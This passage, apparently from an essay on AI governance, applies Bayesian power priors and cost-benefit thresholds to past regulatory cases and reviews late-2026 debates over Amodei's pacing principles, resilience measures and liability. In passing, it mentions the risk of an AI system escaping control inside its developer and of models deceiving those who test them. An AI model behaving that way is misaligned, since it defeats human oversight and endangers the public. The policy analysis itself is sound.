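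The number of incident reports is harder to interpret, since it could rise because AI is becoming more dangerous or because companies are becoming more honest. A better measure is the share of serious incidents that regulators learned about from a required report. Regulators in California and the EU did not learn about the Hugging Face attack that way. Researchers could calculate this share each year from court records, press reports and companies' own disclosures, without first having to agree on how dangerous AI is.

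## Giving the past a weight and using it in a decision

Anyone who has scored the past cases and the short record of AI governance still has to combine them. Counting every case equally would give a treaty on refrigerator gases the same weight as a law on AI. Ignoring the older cases would leave only a handful of recent ones, most of which involve the same few companies. Medical statisticians face a similar choice when they test a treatment and already have results from an earlier trial on somewhat different patients. Their methods also work for counts of governance successes.

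### Updating on counts

Suppose institutions succeed at some unknown rate *p* when they face a serious danger. A common way to estimate *p* from past successes and failures is to start with a Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each rate is before anyone looks at the cases. It has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and its average is *a* / (*a* + *b*). The analyst then adds the number of successes to *a* and the number of failures to *b*. The starting parameters therefore act like imaginary cases counted before the real ones.

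Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst starts from Beta(0.5, 0.5), which amounts to half a success and half a failure. Statisticians often choose this when they want the estimate to depend mostly on the data, and Freitas-Groff used it to estimate the risk from new inventions. If institutions succeeded in six of ten past cases, the distribution becomes Beta(6.5, 4.5) and the estimate is 6.5 / 11, or about 0.59. The true rate has a 95% chance of being between 0.30 and 0.85. The range is wide because ten cases are not many, even if all are fully relevant.

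### Discounting the past cases

In 2000 the statisticians Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen proposed the power prior, a way to make older data count for less. If the older data are six successes and four failures, their likelihood at a success rate *p* is proportional to *p*⁶(1 − *p*)⁴. The power prior raises this expression to a power between 0 and 1, the discount weight. With a weight of 0.2, the exponents become 1.2 and 0.8, so the ten cases count as 1.2 successes and 0.8 failures.

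*From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026) treats the old data as worth roughly the weight multiplied by the number of old cases, so ten cases at a weight of 0.2 count as about two. A weight of 1 gives ordinary updating, and a weight of 0 ignores the past. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials*, which applies the method to two cancer trials, explains that the weight stops at 1 because it generally makes no sense to trust old data more than new data.

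Suppose the analyst also has four recent AI cases, one of which was a success, and counts them in full. These are the estimates, with 95% ranges in brackets:

| Cases counted | Past at full weight | Past at weight 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten past cases | 0.59 (0.30 to 0.85) | 0.57 (0.09 to 0.96) |
| Ten past cases and four AI cases | 0.50 (0.26 to 0.74) | 0.39 (0.09 to 0.74) |

In the first row, cutting the weight by four fifths barely changes the estimate, because the past success rate of 60% is close to the starting estimate of 50%, but it makes the range much wider. In the second row, the same cut lowers the estimate by 11 percentage points, because the success rate is 60% in the past cases and only 25% in the AI cases. The weight matters most when old and new cases disagree. If two of the four AI cases had been successes, the estimate would have been 57% before the cut and 53% after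 it.

Counting the AI cases in full gives them too much weight, because real AI cases overlap. With the correlation of 0.5 used earlier for AI laws, four cases count as only 1.6 independent ones. The estimates would then be 0.55 and 0.46.

### Defending the starting point

As the weight falls, the estimate returns to wherever the analyst started. The choice of Beta(0.5, 0.5) looked harmless, but a pessimist could start from 10% and an optimist from 90%, each with the same strength of one imaginary case. This is what they would conclude from the ten past cases alone:

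| Starting estimate | Past at full weight | Past at weight 0.2 | Past ignored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The pessimist and the optimist end up 7 points apart if they give the past full weight, 27 points apart at a weight of 0.2, and 80 points apart if they ignore it. Someone who dismisses the past gets an answer that comes almost entirely from their starting estimate, so they have more to explain than someone who relies on it. They need to support that estimate with evidence about AI itself, such as how well developers can detect deception.

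### Choosing the weight

Choosing the weight is the weakest part of the method. According to *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials*, this difficulty has been the main criticism of the power prior. Medical researchers can at least compare the patients in two trials, but for governance the best available guide is whether the conditions behind a past result also hold for AI.

Those conditions differ from case to case, and the method allows a separate weight for each case. This is reasonable but easy to abuse. Suppose an analyst gives each of the six successes a weight of 0.1, because AI lacks some condition they needed, and each of the four failures a weight of 0.4, because their causes are still present. The estimate from the past cases falls from 0.57 to 0.34. Swapping the two weights raises it to 0.76. The analyst should therefore write down the reason for each weight, ideally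 before anyone scores the case, and apply the same test to successes and failures.

With enough cases, a hierarchical model can estimate the weight from the data. It assumes that each group of cases has its own success rate and that all these rates come from one wider distribution. The more similar the groups' rates are, the better they predict a new group's rate, and the more weight the past deserves.

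The four invented reference classes from earlier have success rates of 75%, 40%, 25% and 20%. After allowing for chance, the rates vary with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. If AI is a fifth class of the same kind, the 43 cases in these four classes are together worth about five directly relevant cases, so each gets a weight of about 0.12. But four classes are too few to measure the variation well. If the standard deviation were really 10 points, the 43 cases would be worth about 23 directly relevant ones, and if it were 40 points, about half of one.

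Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the weight that gives the best predictions on average. For a single success rate it is

weight = 1 / (1 + 2*ND*),

where *N* is the number of past cases and *D* measures how far the old success rate is from the new one. Suppose the true rate was 60% in the past. For ten past cases, the best weight is about 0.71 if the true rate for AI is 50%, 0.38 if it is 40%, and 0.21 if it is 30%. Nobody knows the true rate for AI, and parts of the derivation assume large samples, so the formula can't simply supply the answer. It is still a useful way to translate a weight into a claim. Someone who proposes a weight of 0.2 for these ten cases is in effect suggesting that institutions will succeed with AI either about half as often as they did before or much more often.

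Under the formula, collecting more history also soon stops helping. If the rates are 60% and 30%, even a thousand past cases count as fewer than three AI cases. Reznik adds that giving full weight to a large body of incompatible data is far worse than using no old data, and that discounting all the data works better than counting a small part of it in full. People who argue from two favourite precedents would therefore do better to use a longer list and discount every case on it.

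The weight doesn't have to be exact. Doubling the best weight reduces accuracy only slightly, and analysts can report results for several weights. *Handling Poor Accrual in Pediatric Trials*, a simulation of trials that recruit too few children, used weights of 0, 0.5 and 1. If governance succeeded in one of four AI cases, the same weights would give estimated success rates of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.50.

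### Mixing two possibilities

A discount weight makes every past case slightly informative. People who think AI is too new for history often have a different idea in mind: the record applies if AI works like earlier technologies, and is useless if it doesn't. They can express this as

chance of success = *qL* + (1 − *q*)*U*,

where *q* is the probability that AI behaves like past cases, *L* is the chance of success if it does, and *U* is the chance if it doesn't. Chen and colleagues describe a medical version that mixes a distribution based on earlier trials with a deliberately vague one.

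With *L* at 0.59, from the ten past cases, the answers are:

| Chance that AI behaves like past cases | *U* = 0.1 | *U* = 0.3 | *U* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 80% | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

For someone who thinks AI is probably different from past technologies, the answer depends almost entirely on *U*. Raising *U* by 10 points raises the answer by 8 points in the top row but by only 2 in the bottom row. Changing *q* matters a lot if *U* is 0.1 and hardly at all if *U* is 0.5. So two people who argue about whether AI resembles past technologies may really disagree about what happens if it doesn't.

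New evidence should change *q* as well, but one success in four AI cases would barely change it, even with a past rate of 60%. The chance of exactly one success in four is about 17% if AI behaves like the past cases, given how uncertain their rate is, and about 16% if AI is different and its success rate could be anything, as in Beta(0.5, 0.5). Even five successes in twenty would favour "AI is different" by only about 1.7 to 1. Counts of AI laws that worked or failed will therefore be slow to settle whether AI is different, and the early signs that each claim of novelty predicts should settle it faster.

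### What the numbers cannot do

A forum essay, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, argues that evidence can't pin down the probability of an AI catastrophe as it can for an asteroid impact. Optimistic and pessimistic theories both predict a year without an AI catastrophe, so the likelihood ratio of such a year is about 1. Some events can also move people's estimates in opposite directions. If a new model finds many software flaws, one person may conclude that AI is advancing faster than humans can control it, and another that the shock will finally make governments act.

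The essay overstates the problem when it claims that a thousand quiet years would leave the disagreement unchanged. That is true only if the pessimistic theory doesn't predict when disaster will come or what will happen first. If a theory predicts disaster within twenty years of AI reaching a certain level of capability, thirty years without one would count against it. But the essay is right about the next few years, when decisions about AI have to be made with little evidence of this kind.

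No weight can turn a success rate for reversible harms into the chance of preventing an irreversible one. The calculation also can't show whether the list of cases is biased. It is mainly useful for identifying which assumption produces a conclusion.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

A decision-maker may not need a precise estimate. Suppose that if institutions fail, the harm will be *H*, and that a precaution would cut the chance of that harm by a fraction *r*. Leaving aside any benefits it brings in other situations, the precaution is worth a cost *C* if

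*C* < (chance of failure) × *r* × *H*.

Suppose a precaution would cut the chance of a $1 trillion harm by a tenth. In the running example, with four AI cases and one success, the chance of failure is 50% if the past has full weight and 70% if it has none. The precaution is therefore worth between $50 billion and $70 billion. Whatever weight the past has, the precaution is worth buying at $20 billion but not at $100 billion.

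The weight affects the decision only if the precaution costs between $50 billion and $70 billion. At $55 billion, the precaution is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 55%, which is the case when the weight is below 0.5. Two people who favour weights of 0.1 and 0.4 should therefore both take the precaution, and they don't need to settle their disagreement about history first.

The other inputs often matter more than the weight. If the harm would be $2 trillion instead of $1 trillion, the precaution is worth $100 billion to $140 billion, a bigger change than any choice of weight could produce. Estimates of *r* can also easily be wrong by a factor of two.

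A poor record doesn't always strengthen the case for more government action, because the precaution may depend on the same institutions. Suppose the precaution cuts the risk by a tenth if institutions succeed half the time, and by proportionally less if they succeed less often. At a success rate of 0.50, it is worth $50 billion. At 0.39, the danger is greater, but the precaution works less well and is worth about $47 billion. Pessimists about governance should therefore look for measures that would still work if officials were slow or badly informed.

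This calculation works best for losses that people can reasonably express in money. For human extinction, *H* is so large that almost any precaution appears worthwhile, including many that conflict with each other. A decision-maker then has to compare precautions by how much risk each one removes and what new risks it creates.

### Resilience or restriction

Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, use history mainly to estimate the drawbacks of precautions and how well they work. They oppose "extraordinary" interventions, and judge how extraordinary a measure is by whether it restricts people because of harms that haven't happened yet, limits the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of making policy. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be.

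Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is nuclear non-proliferation, which took decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation. But governments didn't have to rebuild that system every few years. With AI, Kapoor and Narayanan expect rivals to catch up within months, so governments would have to keep tightening the rules. Controls might spread from chips to downloadable models, then to online access and even to the movement of researchers.

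They also cite a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped with a crime. This example is less one-sided than they suggest, because Congress narrowed an excessive proposal through the normal process. They acknowledge that societies have sometimes accepted greater government power, as when dynamite terrorism contributed to the growth of federal surveillance in the United States.

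Their alternative is resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Ways to build it include paying people to report software flaws, using AI to test the defences of hospitals and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures help whichever model an attacker uses. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence, though they accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time.

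The value of a restriction depends partly on how long it lasts. For example, suppose a restriction stops 80% of attacks for six months, until attackers can download an equally capable model, while better defences stop 30% indefinitely. If attacks arrive evenly over five years, the restriction prevents 8% of them and the defences prevent 30%. But if hospitals and software companies use the six months to build those defences, the restriction contributes more than the 8% it prevents directly. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release, which they regard as a fairly mild measure, could give defenders time to prepare.

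Their case is strongest for misuse that society can survive and learn from, and weaker for an AI system that escapes control inside the company building it. The federal government also has a poor record of preparing for technological harm, so the low cost of resilience on paper is weak evidence of how much resilience the government will deliver.

### Pacing the frontier

The main proposal for restriction in late 2026 came from the head of a company that it would restrict. In September Amodei called for slower progress, and in November set out five principles for American legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them:

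- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Outside evaluators would work inside companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
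- The law would limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) puts the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has already adopted its own 14-day wait, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it could become longer.

Amodei opposes a general pause, arguing that it is infeasible and would give up great benefits, and that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first. The argument for slowing down is mostly an inside view. In 2023, when others called for a pause, models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous AI. Amodei thinks that today's models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. This reasoning depends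 on whether researchers would use the time well and whether rivals would slow down too, and hardly at all on how well institutions handled ozone or aviation.

A fixed wait slows AI development more as development speeds up, without any official having to notice the change, and the institutional record makes that advantage attractive. Suppose a company takes 120 days to build each new model with the help of the last. A 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to 210 days, cutting the pace by 43%. If AI shortened the work to 30 days, the same wait would stretch the cycle to 120 days and cut the pace by 75%. A 14-day wait would cut the pace of the original 120-day cycle by only about 10%. The real effect would be smaller in each case, because developers could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

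The power to block a model is useful only if the regulator can judge quickly and withstand pressure. The financial crisis and the 737 MAX are reasons to doubt that regulators always can. Embedded evaluators give a regulator information, but someone has to be willing to act on it. The precedent for them is also mixed, since bank supervisors worked inside the largest American banks before 2008 and still didn't prevent the crisis.

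Other companies have made similar requests. According to VandeHei and Allen, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on the day of Amodei's second essay, which companies could cross only after proving their safeguards. In September the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but eleven weeks after the first essay no new laws had passed. Eleven weeks is short compared with any of the past cases, but long enough for companies to release several new models.

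### Who would benefit from the rules

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects that Amodei's plan is "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. The fixed costs of compliance that large laboratories can absorb are too high for smaller companies. A $10 million model test, for example, would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion but half the revenue of one that earns $20 million. Sacks adds that such rules make no sense for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

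Exempting small developers would answer much of this objection, and Amodei's principles are aimed at frontier models anyway. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that people can download and modify, and an exemption would leave some of these uncovered.

A company's interest in a rule is a reason to examine the rule's details, but it doesn't show that the rule is bad. DuPont stood to gain from limits on CFCs, and the limits still helped the ozone layer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, treats a similar conflict of interest as a reason to question whether the AI industry should police itself. He agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning it while its chief executive, Amodei, proposed how to slow it down. The two are closer on self-regulation than Karpf's title suggests. Amodei now argues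 that nobody should trust it as a complete solution, because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public.

Sacks would let companies slow down on their own and leave the rest to product liability, under which people harmed by a product can sue its maker. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks rejected both a government approval process and an exemption from antitrust law, which he said would let the companies form a cartel. The European Union is also extending its strict product liability rules to cover standalone software from 9 December 2026. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks suggested that fears of harm from AI were "becoming a panic".

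Liability suits harms that victims can trace to a company able to pay for them. Victims of leaded petrol couldn't do this, because nobody could prove which fuel had damaged a particular child. A catastrophe could cause more harm than the company responsible can pay for. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the company can lose only what it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $10 billion. It would have no financial reason to spend $20 billion to remove the risk, although society would gain a net $30 billion if it did. Companies also can't easily agree to slow down together if antitrust law treats the agreement as a cartel, and a company that slows down alone could lose the market.

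### Where the weight would change the policy

Some measures are worth having at any weight. In the running example, an audit rule that costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion harm by 1% is worth between $5 billion and $7 billion. Kapoor and Narayanan note that both optimists and pessimists already support audits. Sacks could still object to the burden on small firms, but that objection concerns *C* and whom the rule should cover.

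For more burdensome measures, such as government power to block models or limits on downloadable ones, the rivals disagree mainly about how much risk the measure would remove and how large its downsides would be. Changing the weight on the whole record from 0.2 to 0.5 would do little to settle that. The history of the particular instrument is more useful, for example how long export controls kept encryption out of foreign hands or what bank supervisors did with their access. An analyst with time to study only a few past cases should choose cases like these.
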